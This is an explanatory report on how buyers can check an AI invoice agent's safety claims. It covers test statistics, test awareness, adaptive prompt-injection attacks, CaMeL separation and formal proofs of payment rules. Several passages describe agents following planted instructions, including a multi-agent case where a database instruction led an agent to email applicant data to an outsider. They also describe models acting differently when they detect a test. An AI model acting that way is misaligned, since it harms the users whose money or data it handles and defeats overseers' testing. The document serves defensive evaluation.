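Suppose the harness has no faults and the invoice agent makes no wrong payments in 300 tests. Its failure rate could still be above zero, because an agent that fails rarely will often get through 300 invoices without a mistake. If the agent fails on a fraction p of invoices and the tests are independent, the chance of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run:

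(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is approximately 3/n

If an agent passes all 300 tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, because an agent that fails 1% or more of the time would pass all 300 at most 5% of the time. For a wholesaler with 2,000 invoices a month, this result cannot rule out errors on 20 invoices a month, although the true number may be much lower.

Readers can use the approximation 3/n to check other claims. If the agent processes 500 test invoices without an error, the upper bound on its error rate is 0.6%, or 12 bad invoices a month. To show that the wholesaler should expect no more than one a month, the vendor would need about 6,000 tests without an error. A single error in 300 tests raises the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

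The bound is valid only if the tests are independent and resemble the wholesaler's invoices. A vendor might make 300 invoices from 30 templates by changing the names and amounts. If all ten copies of a template succeed or fail together, the vendor has in effect run 30 tests, and the bound is about 9.5%, or 190 invoices a month. A vendor that tests 300 neatly typed invoices also learns little about how its agent handles the scanned and handwritten ones that some suppliers send.

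A low failure rate is less reassuring when the failures come from attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. An attacker could make 100 tries by sending two forged invoices to each of the vendor's 50 customers. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, suggests measuring attacks over several attempts for more realistic results.

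Repeating ordinary tasks also helps show whether an agent's failures are predictable. Steel.dev, which compiles benchmark scores, describes a measure from τ-bench called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all k independent tries at the same task. Two agents could both complete 90% of tasks on average but have different pass^8 scores. One always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, so its pass^8 is 90%. The other has a 10% chance of failing on any try, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The wholesaler could learn to handle the invoices that the first agent gets wrong, but it could not predict where the second would fail.

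### Publishing the best run

These calculations assume that the vendor ran the test once. An agent with a true failure rate of 2% has a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of a clean run on 100 tasks. If the vendor runs the test ten times and publishes the best result, the chance that at least one run is clean rises to 1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰, or 76%. In both cases, the vendor would publish the same statement, "no failures in 100 tasks".

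The table shows how much the extra runs weaken the evidence, assuming that a sound vendor's agent fails on 0.1% of tasks, an unsound vendor's fails on 2%, and the wholesaler initially thinks 60% of vendors are sound.

| Result the vendor publishes | Sound vendors that can publish it | Unsound vendors that can publish it | Chance that a vendor with this result is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failures in 100 tasks, one run | 90% | 13% | 91% |
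| No failures in 100 tasks, best of ten runs | Almost 100% | 76% | 66% |
| At most one failure in 300 tasks, one run | 96% | 1.7% | 99% |
| At most one failure in 300 tasks, best of ten runs | Almost 100% | 15% | 91% |

If a vendor publishes only the best of ten short runs, even a strong test becomes almost as uninformative as the security badge, which most unsound vendors also held. A longer test is harder to pass by luck, but it is sensible to allow one failure, because 26% of sound vendors would fail a 300-task test that allowed none.

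To measure how much luck can affect a score, Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent 23 times on a test suite called LiveMCPBench. Its scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% and averaged 69.4%. A vendor that published only the best run would have overstated the agent's average score by more than seven percentage points.

Vendors can publish misleading test results without meaning to deceive anyone. A developer runs the test, sees two failures, rewrites a prompt and tests again, then stops at the first clean result. Some of the changes may have improved the agent and others may have done nothing, but the developer cannot tell from the final score whether the agent improved or the run was lucky. To find out, the developer needs to run the test again on new invoices after the last change.

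### How tests differ from real use

A developer who repeatedly changes a product after testing it can also fit it to the test. If the developer adds a rule for each failed invoice, the agent will eventually pass all 300 but may do no better than before on 300 new ones. In the extreme case, the product contains the test answers. According to *TAU-bench Airline*, Princeton's leaderboard removed one agent's results in December 2025 because the agent's scaffold contained examples from the test.

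The scaffold can affect a score as much as the model does. Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an article on a technology blog, describes a model that scored 99.9% on a set of puzzles with its developer's scaffold and 62.7% with a neutral one. Both figures are correct, but a buyer needs the score for the scaffold it will use.

Unlike test suites, attackers change their methods when an attack fails. Ma and colleagues built AutoDojo to imitate this. It gives an AI model a list of attacks with their success rates, then prompts it to work out why some failed and write a new one. The loop runs only six times for each target and uses no inside knowledge of the agent or its defenses.

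One of the tested filters, PIGuard, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but the adapted attacks succeeded 28% of the time. Defenses that restrict what an agent can do generally held up better than filters that look for suspicious wording. One such restrictive defense, ROPE, lets the agent use a sensitive value, such as an account number, only if the value came from the user, much as the invoice agent's scaffold rejects accounts that aren't on the supplier list.

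The AutoDojo experiments also suggest that an invoice agent does relatively risky work. Attacks succeeded most often when the user told the agent to do whatever a document asked. A task like "pay the bill in this file" leaves less to the document, but the document still supplies the amount and the payee. A vendor that tests its agent with instructions that spell out every detail may therefore underestimate the danger.

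Scoring can also hide failures. Code that checks only the final payment will pass an agent that pays the right supplier without looking for a matching order, even though that agent may pay a duplicate invoice later. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Cao, Driouich and Thomas that in 27% to 78% of reported successes, agents reached the right result but broke the required procedure.

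Vendors may use an AI model to grade outcomes that are hard to check with code, such as the tone of a reply to a supplier, but this can make scores less reliable. In LiveMCPBench, an AI model writes new marking criteria for every run and applies them. The expert reviewers disagreed with 31% of its verdicts, compared with 10% of the verdicts on τ-bench's retail tasks, which rely mainly on database checks. The test suites and agents differed, so the grader may not explain the whole gap.

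Consistency doesn't make a grader right, either. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a rule that accepts any answer containing "Paris" when the question is about the capital of France. The rule would accept "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is" every time.

Results go out of date when the model developer updates the rented model, and the tests can also stop working. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a suite of computer tasks, in which 28 tasks needed repair. Of those, 43% depended on outside software or web pages that had since changed.

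Finally, a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test, which is known as test awareness. For example, an agent could recognize a test from invoices sent by "Test Supplier Ltd" to an imitation bank with no transaction history. Running more of the same tests doesn't correct for this, because the agent may behave equally well in all of them. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening.

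### Remedies

The easiest remedy is for the vendor to email its customers a dated test plan in advance, stating the version of the agent, the tasks, the number of runs, the scoring rules and the pass mark. The vendor may still practice in private, but lucky practice runs will not help it if the planned test uses new invoices. An agent with a 2% failure rate would again have only a 13% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure.

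A vendor that registers its test plans in advance could still register ten and publicise only one result, so it should also publish every run, including those it abandoned. Buyers can then see the average and spread of the results. They still have to trust the vendor not to hide any runs, because even a test record that outsiders can re-run doesn't prove that there were no other runs.

Vendors can pin versions so that a test result is not applied to an agent that has since been updated. The vendor asks the model developer for a fixed, dated version of the model instead of the newest one, and records that version together with the prompts and tools. When any of these changes, the old result no longer applies and the vendor repeats the test. Pinning does not correct for a test that was too easy.

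Held-out tests, which nobody working on the agent has seen, prevent the vendor from fitting the product to the test. They are hard to keep secret in a company of five, but a customer or a freelance bookkeeper could write them. They also have to be replaced over time, because once the developers have studied an invoice the agent got wrong and fixed the agent, that invoice is no longer held out.

An outside operator can keep the tests secret, count the runs and choose the attacks. Of these remedies, only outside testing doesn't depend mainly on the vendor's honesty, though the vendor usually pays the operator. Artificial Analysis and the Princeton team test well-known models on public suites, which doesn't help a company with its own scaffold. Such a company would have to hire a tester or seek certification, for example under AIUC-1, a standard for agents that involves outside testing.

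Even with all these steps, the attacks are realistic only if the tester adapts them to the agent. A small vendor can do this with AutoDojo's public code. Test awareness is harder to deal with. The vendor can use realistic invoices and compare the agent's behavior in tests with its behavior in customers' logs, but neither step rules it out.

### What a good report contains

Large AI developers publish system cards, documents that describe how they tested a system and what problems they found. Most of these cover models. Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific cards for only four of the 30 products they studied: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. HubSpot said that an outside firm had tested the security of its Breeze agents, but it published no method or results. A small vendor can link to the card for the model it rents, but that card will not cover the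 vendor's own scaffold.

Even large companies often leave out details that a reader needs. Marie (2026) complains in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that developers publish agent scores with very little information about the setup, prompts, tools or method. The invoice vendor could supply this information in two pages. The table gives an invented example.

| Part of the report | What the invoice vendor might write |
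|---|---|
| Product | Agent version 4.2, with the model version dated 1 October, the standard bank and accounting connections, and approval required above $5,000 |
| Plan | We emailed it to all customers on 2 November. The pass mark was at most two wrong payments in 600. |
| Ordinary invoices | A freelance bookkeeper wrote 600 new ones. The agent paid one to the wrong supplier and sent nine to a person unnecessarily. |
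| Attacks | We used 300 forged invoices and adapted them over six rounds. In seven cases the agent tried to pay an unlisted account, and the scaffold blocked all seven payments. |
| Scoring | Code checked the simulated bank's records. A person reviewed 50 verdicts and corrected one. |
| Runs | Two. The first stopped after 80 invoices because the simulated mailbox failed. We have attached both sets of results. |
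| Not tested | Instructions hidden in tool descriptions, attempts to change the supplier list, and invoices in languages other than English |
| Expiry | We will repeat the test when the model, prompts or tools change, and after six months in any case. |

The attack results show separately how the model and the scaffold performed. The attacks fooled the model seven times, so the customers' safety depended on the account check, and a buyer can ask for evidence about that check. The wholesaler can also see from the list of untested items that the vendor hasn't yet ruled out an attacker changing the supplier list.

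A vendor that reports one wrong payment in 600 test invoices gives stronger evidence of safety than a competitor that advertises "no failures in 100 invoices", even though the competitor's result looks better. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.8% for the vendor and about 3% for the competitor. For a customer with 2,000 invoices a month, those bounds correspond to 16 and 60 bad invoices. If the competitor doesn't disclose how many times it ran its test, even 3% may be too low, because it may have published only its best run.

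## Proofs and test records that others can re-run

A buyer who reads a vendor's test report has to trust that the vendor ran the tests and reported the results correctly. The vendor can reduce the need for that trust by providing a re-runnable artifact, which is a package of code, data, proofs or signed records that lets an outsider repeat a check and get the same answer. Vendors use the word "proof" for several different kinds of artifact. A repeatable test package lets someone else run the test, a cryptographic record shows that a stated test ran on a stated system, and a mathematical proof shows that a piece of code obeys a written rule for every possible input.

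| Evidence | What it establishes | What the buyer must still trust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeatable test package | The packaged agent gets about the reported score | That customers use the same agent | A few days' work, then model fees for each run |
| Signed log | Who recorded a result, and that nobody has changed it since | That the result was true to begin with | Almost nothing |
| Secure-hardware record | Stated code produced the result from stated data | The maker of the hardware, and the quality of the test | Perhaps five times normal running costs on suitable chips |
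| Zero-knowledge proof of a reply | A particular model produced the reply | That the model is right for the job | Roughly 40 to 95 times the normal computation |
| Mathematical proof | The code obeys a rule for all inputs | The rule itself, and whatever the proof assumes | Falling quickly, but writing the rule still takes skill |

### Repeatable tests

The invoice vendor could put its test harness in a container, a file that bundles a program with the exact libraries and system files it needs, so it runs the same way on another computer. The package would also hold the scaffold, the test invoices, the scoring code and the dated version of the model. A live mailbox or bank would return different results on each run, so the vendor would record the tools' replies and the package would play them back.

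Recorded replies work only if the agent makes the same requests on each run. If it looks up order 4417 on the second run instead of order 4471, the recording has no reply for it. A simulated accounting program can handle either request but takes longer to build.

The vendor can also record the model's replies. An outsider can then replay the test on any laptop and get identical results without paying for the model. The replay can confirm that the scaffold blocked every payment to an unlisted account, but it provides no evidence of how the model would treat a new invoice. Testing that requires calling the live model, whose replies vary from run to run.

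Some of the variation is deliberate, because models usually choose each word partly at random. But when the AI company Thinking Machines switched off the random choice and sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times, it got 80 different outputs, a result that Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) restates. Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the load on the server keeps changing. A server handles requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the chips add numbers. Because computers round as they add, the order can change the total. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 from left to right, but to 101 if the machine adds the two small numbers first. A difference like this can change which of two closely ranked words the model chooses, and the rest of the reply then differs too.

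Thinking Machines wrote code that keeps the order of calculations fixed whatever the batch size. All the outputs then matched, but speed fell by about 34%. Only the company that runs the model can install such code, so a vendor that rents its model usually can't offer exact repeatability.

An outsider should therefore expect a re-run to produce a similar number of errors, not identical text. Suppose the vendor reported one wrong payment in 600 and a re-run produces three. If the agent hasn't changed, each of the four errors was about equally likely to occur in either run, so the vendor's run would contain at most one of them 31% of the time (5/16), which is no cause for suspicion. If the re-run produces seven, that chance falls to 3.5% (9/256), and the outsider should ask what has changed.

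If processing an invoice costs five cents, an invented price, re-running 900 test invoices costs $45. The outsider can also change the invoices, add new attacks and check whether the harness has the scoring faults that are common in public benchmarks. A vendor may still refuse to share the package, because anyone who has it can read the prompts.

### Signed records and secure hardware

A vendor that wants to keep its prompts secret can publish a signed record. It computes a hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file changes, and signs the list of hashes with a digital key. If it sends the record to a public log that accepts only additions, it can't quietly replace a bad result later. It can also publish the hash of its test invoices before the test and reveal the invoices afterwards, so anyone can check that it didn't swap them.

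All this costs almost nothing, but a vendor can sign an invented result as easily as a real one, so a signature is little help in telling sound vendors from unsound ones.

Secure hardware closes part of that gap. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) designed a test for cases where a model's owner and the tester don't trust each other. The test runs in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read or alter.

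1. The enclave starts, and the chip signs a hash of the loaded software with a key that nobody can extract.
2. The tester and the model's owner check the signature and the hash. Each then sends its files in encrypted form, and neither can read the other's.
3. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the hashes of the model, test code and data to the result.
4. The statement goes into a public log. A user who later talks to a model in another enclave can check that its hash matches the tested one.

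Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of Meta's small Llama 3.1 model on Amazon's enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The run cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics chip. Most of that 48-fold difference came from the enclaves' lack of a graphics chip, since the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. The researchers expect an overhead as low as five times with graphics chips that support enclaves.

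The buyer still has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves. Repeating the test on different makers' hardware would make the result more trustworthy, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the secrets.

The invoice vendor has a further difficulty because its rented model runs on the model developer's servers. The vendor's own enclave could cover the scaffold, the test and the replies it received, but the wholesaler would have to trust the model developer about which model sent them. The record also wouldn't show whether the vendor had first practiced the test ten times on another computer.

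### Proofs of which model replied

A zero-knowledge proof could show that a particular model produced a given reply. Such a proof lets one party convince another that a calculation gave a stated result without revealing the private numbers used in it. The model developer first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). For each reply, the developer then produces a proof that a model with those weights generated the reply. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), checking such a proof takes little computation, and the company that produces it does nearly all the computing.

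The overhead of proving a model's replies has been falling but remains high. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a prototype called FlashProve. Pogorelec (2026) puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports that another system takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a reply as to compute it, and that the proof costs 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens.

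| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model shown | 400 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
| Keeps the weights secret | Yes | No, so it suits models whose weights are public |
| What one proof covers | By default, a single token | The whole reply, including where it stops |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB | About 140 MB for 4,096 tokens |

Both systems replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, because a proof requires a calculation with exactly one right answer. This changes the model's behavior slightly. In Solberg's main test, the whole-number version's first choice of token matched the original model's at 86.3% of positions.

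Much faster methods check only part of the calculation, so they give a weaker guarantee. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes one that reveals the values along a path through the network. It takes milliseconds, whereas zkLLM, an older system that proves the whole calculation, needed 388 seconds for a model with 7 billion parameters.

If the invoice agent made five requests of 4,096 tokens for each of the wholesaler's 2,000 invoices, full proofs at Sable's price would cost $640 a month, while the wholesaler would pay only about $1,000 a month for the whole service. The proofs would show that nobody had substituted a cheaper model, but not whether the model had read the invoices correctly, since a reply can be proved just as well when a forger has fooled the model. They are therefore useful against a dishonest hosting company but reveal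 hardly anything about how safe the agent is.

### Mathematical proofs about code

Formal verification means proving that a program obeys a specification, which is a rule written in a precise logical language. A small program called a proof checker checks every step of the proof. The proof covers all inputs that the specification allows, whereas a program that passes 300 tests without a failure could still fail 1% of the time.

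Such proofs used to be far too expensive for a small company. The usual example is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose roughly 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its Claude models, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs in them. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

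Nobody needs to read all those lines. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again.

The proofs for the 123 libraries are not directly comparable to the seL4 proof, which shows that the code does exactly what its specification requires. For the libraries, Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many odd inputs to see whether it crashes. The project automatically converted these tests into specifications (OpenNET, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, 2026). The guarantee covers 239 test entry points, inputs under 64 MB and a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). It rules out crashes,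 memory errors and failed internal checks, but a program could still misread $1,240 as $12,400.

Other teams report similar progress. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86 chips, which most office computers and servers use. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the cryptography company Succinct reports that verifying the mathematics of its VEIL design took one to two times as long as writing the paper about the design and exposed a real bug.

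For the invoice vendor, these methods can cover the scaffold but not the model's judgment. Nobody knows how to write "recognize a genuine invoice" in logic, so there is nothing precise to prove about the model. The practical approach is to prove that the scaffold enforces rules such as "never pay an unlisted account", which limit the damage whatever the model does.

### Separating instructions from data

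The more of an agent's safety depends on ordinary code, the more a proof can cover. A design called CaMeL puts the agent's plan out of an attacker's reach. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it as using two models. One sees only the user's request and writes the plan. The other reads untrusted material, such as invoices, but can't use any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks a security policy before each tool call.

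The invoice agent's plan might be a short program that lists the usual steps, from opening the invoice to scheduling the payment. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to forward the last ten emails, the reading model may try to follow it, but the plan has no step for forwarding emails and the invoice can't add one.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured CaMeL's benefit with 949 attack cases and five models, in a version of AgentDojo where several agents share the work. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Nearly all the improvement came from two older models. No attack succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, although the researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might.

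The protection makes agents less useful. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls CaMeL's task performance comparable to that of an unprotected agent, but when Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on 112 professional tasks from another benchmark, the models completed 21.6 percentage points fewer tasks on average with CaMeL. The two strongest completed 13.4 points fewer. Agents may do worse partly because they have to plan before seeing the data. For a vendor with a strong model, the benchmark shows a clear drop in completed tasks and almost no benefit. The argument for CaMeL is that its guarantee also applies to attacks that no benchmark contains.

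The guarantee can fail when agents pass work to each other. In one experiment with three agents, all using CaMeL, a database agent fetched details of job applicants, a coordinating agent summarized them, and a third agent was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outsider. The coordinator included this instruction in its message to the third agent, which treated the whole message as a trusted request and sent the email. Passing data and instructions through separate channels reduced the attack's success rate to zero, but lowered performance on the professional tasks by a further 3.2 points. A buyer should therefore ask whether and how the vendor's agent hands work to other agents.

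CaMeL's separation alone also doesn't stop a forger who puts their own account number on an invoice, because paying the invoice is part of the plan and the account number is only data. Stopping the payment requires a security policy, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without any. The vendor has to write such a policy itself, and it can be simple enough to prove.

### Proving a $500 limit

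Suppose the wholesaler lowers its approval threshold from $5,000 to $500 and wants proof that no larger payment can leave without approval. The vendor first has to make the rule exact:

For every payment p that has left: if amount(p) > 500, then some approval a covers p.

An approval covers a payment if a person on the wholesaler's list of approvers gave it before the payment was sent, for the same account and amount, and no other payment has used it. Without the words "the same account", the agent could get approval to pay a real supplier and then send the money to a different account.

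The vendor then sends every payment through one small piece of code, a gate, with three instructions:

1. If the amount is $500 or less, send the payment.
2. If it is more, look for an unused approval for the same account and amount. If there is one, mark it as used and send the payment.
3. Otherwise, hold the payment.

The proof works by induction, which means showing that the rule holds at the start and that no step can break it. The rule holds at the start because no payments have left. Suppose it holds after some number of steps. If the next step isn't a payment, the rule still holds because no new payment leaves and the software never deletes approvals. If the gate sends a payment under instruction 1, the amount is at most $500. If it sends one under instruction 2, an approval covers the new payment, and the earlier payments keep their own approvals. Under instruction 3, no payment leaves.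 The rule therefore holds after every step, however long the agent runs.

The model's only role in this argument is to make payment requests, and the argument is valid for any request. The rule would therefore hold even if an attacker wrote all of the model's output.

The proof does depend on some facts outside the gate. The gate must be the agent's only route to the bank, so a separate refund program with its own bank login would bypass it. The system must let only people create approvals. If the wholesaler approves payments by replying to an email, an agent that can send mail from the same mailbox could approve its own payments. All amounts must be in dollars. The code that runs must also be the code that the vendor verified, which build records would need to show.

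### What the proof leaves open

An approver can still make a mistake. If the approval screen shows a summary written by the model, a forged invoice can affect what the approver reads. The vendor could prove that the screen shows the real account number and marks new accounts in red, but not that the approver looks at either. If 800 of the wholesaler's 2,000 monthly invoices are over $500, checking them at two minutes each takes about 27 hours a month, and a tired approver may start approving them without reading them.

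A forger can also stay under the limit. Ten invoices for $499 would take $4,990 without breaking the rule. A daily cap on unapproved payments would only limit the loss, because it has to leave room for the wholesaler's 1,200 genuine invoices below the threshold. If those average $200, they add up to about $12,000 per working day, so a cap of $15,000 would still let through six forged invoices of $499 on an average day. Proving a second rule would be more effective, namely that unapproved payments can go only to accounts that a person has put on the supplier list. The wholesaler can also set limits at its own bank.

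A wrong specification is the hardest problem to notice. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), written by two employees of a verification company, gives an example from mathematics. Researchers gave an AI model the false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51, when the right answer is 45. The model translated the statement into logic but specified that x was a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible condition, so a proof checker would accept a proof of the false statement.

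The $500 rule could go wrong in the same way. If the specification covers "payments" but the software calls some transfers "refunds", the proof is valid but refunds of any size can still go out. A broken gate that never sends any money would also satisfy the rule.

*Verified but Vacuous* (2026) separates three tests for an AI-written proof: whether the checker accepts it, whether the specification refers to the rules in question, and whether the specification captures what the user wanted. A proof can pass either of the first two tests and fail the third. Tolmach and Klaus cite a study in which software accepted 89.5% of the mathematical statements an AI agent wrote, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Even careful teams make such mistakes; Succinct found an error in the part of its own work that the checker accepts without proof, and the error had weakened one of its theorems.

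A proof can also be about the wrong program. Sometimes an AI model writes a simplified description of the code and proves things about the description instead. Tolmach and Klaus mention a case where researchers asked Claude to describe the design of Etcd, a working database program. The description passed every check, but it was essentially copied from a published textbook-style description and had little to do with Etcd. Tolmach and Klaus recommend translating code by fixed rules, or at least running the program and its description on the same inputs and comparing the results. The gate is short enough for the vendor to verify its actual code.

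In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about these methods but observes that people use "formally verified" to mean many different things. The phrase on a vendor's website is therefore weak evidence until the vendor supplies the rule it proved and the assumptions behind the proof.

### Who re-runs the check

The wholesaler has nobody who could open a container or run a proof checker, but it can still check the $500 rule itself, because the rule fits in one sentence. The bookkeeper can ask whether the rule covers refunds and foreign currency, and who is on the list of approvers. These questions could reveal an error in the specification that the proof checker would never detect.

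Someone else has to do the technical part. A larger customer with its own programmers might do it, or the vendor could pay a security auditor. Least Authority's *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026) reports that auditors are using formal methods more as AI tools get better at them, though the company sells such audits. An AI coding agent could also run the package for the wholesaler and explain the results, but it would be less reliable at judging the specification. In one study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

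A published package can discourage cheating even if most buyers never open it. If a vendor has 50 customers and each independently has a 2% chance of getting someone to re-run the package in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. If the vendor shows the package to only one customer, the chance is 2%.

A package that nobody has opened is much weaker evidence than one that has been independently re-run. Suppose the wholesaler initially thinks 60% of vendors are sound. Suppose also that 90% of sound vendors publish a package with a good result, and so do 50% of unsound ones, expecting that no one will check. Seeing such a package should raise the wholesaler's estimate that a vendor is sound to 73%. If only 5% of unsound vendors have a package that also survives an independent re-run, a successful re-run raises the estimate to 96%. These rates are invented, but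 because a re-run can add this much, the wholesaler should ask the vendor who re-ran the package, when, who paid, what result they got, and whether the hash they recorded matches the version on offer.

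## Records of what the software is made of

A test report or proof covers one version of the agent, which may not be the version that customers use. Provenance, a verifiable record of which source, components and build process produced a piece of software, helps an outsider check that the two versions match. Software companies developed most provenance methods before AI agents existed, so there is evidence of how well they work against real attacks.

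### Component lists

The five people at the invoice vendor built their agent mostly from packages, ready-made code that other people maintain and usually give away. The scaffold might use 40 packages directly, for jobs such as reading PDF files, and those 40 might depend on another 700. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the packages by name and version in a format that programs can read, usually SPDX or CycloneDX.

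Suppose a researcher discovers that a certain version of the PDF reader lets an attacker take over the computer with a specially made invoice. Once the fault is in a public database, a scanning program can match it to the vendor's SBOM in seconds. The wholesaler's IT contractor could run the scanner without seeing the vendor's code, then ask when the vendor will upgrade. A match doesn't prove that the agent is vulnerable, because the scaffold may never use the faulty part of the package.

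A list may produce no match because it is incomplete. Prado, Boinot and colleagues (*Mind the Gap*, 2026) ran three popular SBOM tools on 2,050 JavaScript projects and 1,276 Rust projects. They compared the results with each project's lockfile, which records the exact version of every package the project installs.

| Tool | Share of JavaScript packages listed | Share of Rust packages listed |
|---|---|---|
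| cdxgen | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Syft | 43.8% | 100% |
| Trivy | 32.7% | 83.9% |

The low scores are less alarming than they look, because Syft and Trivy often leave out development dependencies, packages that programmers use to build and test a product but that don't run in the finished version. Prado and colleagues want those listed too, because attackers have targeted development tools, but they found that the SBOM standards don't define which packages belong on a list. Syft and Trivy failed more clearly when the researchers removed the lockfiles, producing empty lists.

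Scanners also disagree. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a comparison in which nine scanners reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable packages in the same application. A buyer that compares two vendors by their number of known faults may only be comparing their scanners, so it should run the same scanner on both vendors' component lists.

### From source code to a signed release

A component list is only a claim until something connects it to the software customers use. The developer of the invoice agent could make that connection for version 4.2 in five steps.

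1. One programmer changes the code and another approves the change. The online store that holds the code records a hash of the approved source.
2. A build service, which is a rented computer that starts clean for each job, fetches that source and the packages in the lockfile. It checks every package against its recorded hash and packs everything into a container.
3. The service writes a statement that a container with this hash came from this source by these instructions. A common framework for such statements is in-toto. It can also require that the output of each step match the input of the next, so swapping a file between two steps breaks the chain.
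4. The service signs the statement through Sigstore, a free public system. Ordinary signing depends on a secret key that a small company can lose or leak. With Sigstore, the build service proves its identity, gets a certificate that lasts about ten minutes, signs the statement and throws the key away. A public log keeps the signature.
5. The vendor starts the container on its server.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a public standard that grades this kind of record. SLSA's *Build* defines four levels, from 0 to 3. Level 0 provides no guarantees. Level 1 requires a record of how the vendor built the package, which helps catch mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign the record, which guards against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened build service, which guards against tampering during the build.

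A reproducible build allows a more direct check. If someone else builds the same source with the same tools and gets a bit-for-bit identical file, then nothing was added during the build. Builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as a timestamp stored in a file, and the vendor has to remove these differences first. Whoever rebuilds the agent also needs its source code, so a vendor that keeps its code secret would have to give an auditor access to it.

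| Part of the release | What a tool can check for the buyer | What would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Component list | No listed package has a known serious fault | Unreported faults and unlisted packages |
| Source record | A second person approved the change | A bad change that the second person missed |
| Signed build statement | The container's hash, source and build service are the expected ones | Malicious code that entered before or during the build |
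| Independent rebuild | A second build gives the same hash | Malicious code in the source |
| Running service | Usually nothing | Any other software the vendor puts on its server |

The gap in the last row is serious for the wholesaler, because it uses the agent over the internet and never receives the container. The vendor could show it flawless records for version 4.2 while running 4.3. A customer that runs the scaffold on its own computers can check the hash against the records before starting the software. The wholesaler has to trust the vendor unless the vendor uses a secure enclave that signs a hash of the software it has loaded.

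Like signed test results, signed builds are weak evidence that a vendor is sound. They are useful mainly for tying stronger evidence to a particular version of the software. If an outside tester's report and the proof of the $500 limit both include the hash of version 4.2, the vendor can't pass them off as evidence about a later version.

### Attacks that carried valid signatures

In 2020, the US company SolarWinds sent customers an update to its network monitoring program, Orion, that contained a back door. Attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had planted a program on the company's build server. Whenever an Orion build started, this program replaced one source file with a malicious version, then restored the original. The stored source code looked clean, and SolarWinds signed the update as usual. As many as 18,000 customers installed it. An independent rebuild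 from the clean source would have produced a different file and exposed the swap.

A rebuild gives much less protection against the people who write the source. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years helping to maintain xz, a free compression tool in most versions of Linux, and gained authority to release it. In early 2024, Jia Tan released two versions with a back door that could let an attacker control some servers. Most of the malicious code was in the public source, disguised as test files. The script that activated it was only in the release package, so comparing the package with the source would have revealed a difference. But a trusted maintainer might also have added the script to the source. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the back door after noticing that logins took about half a second too long.

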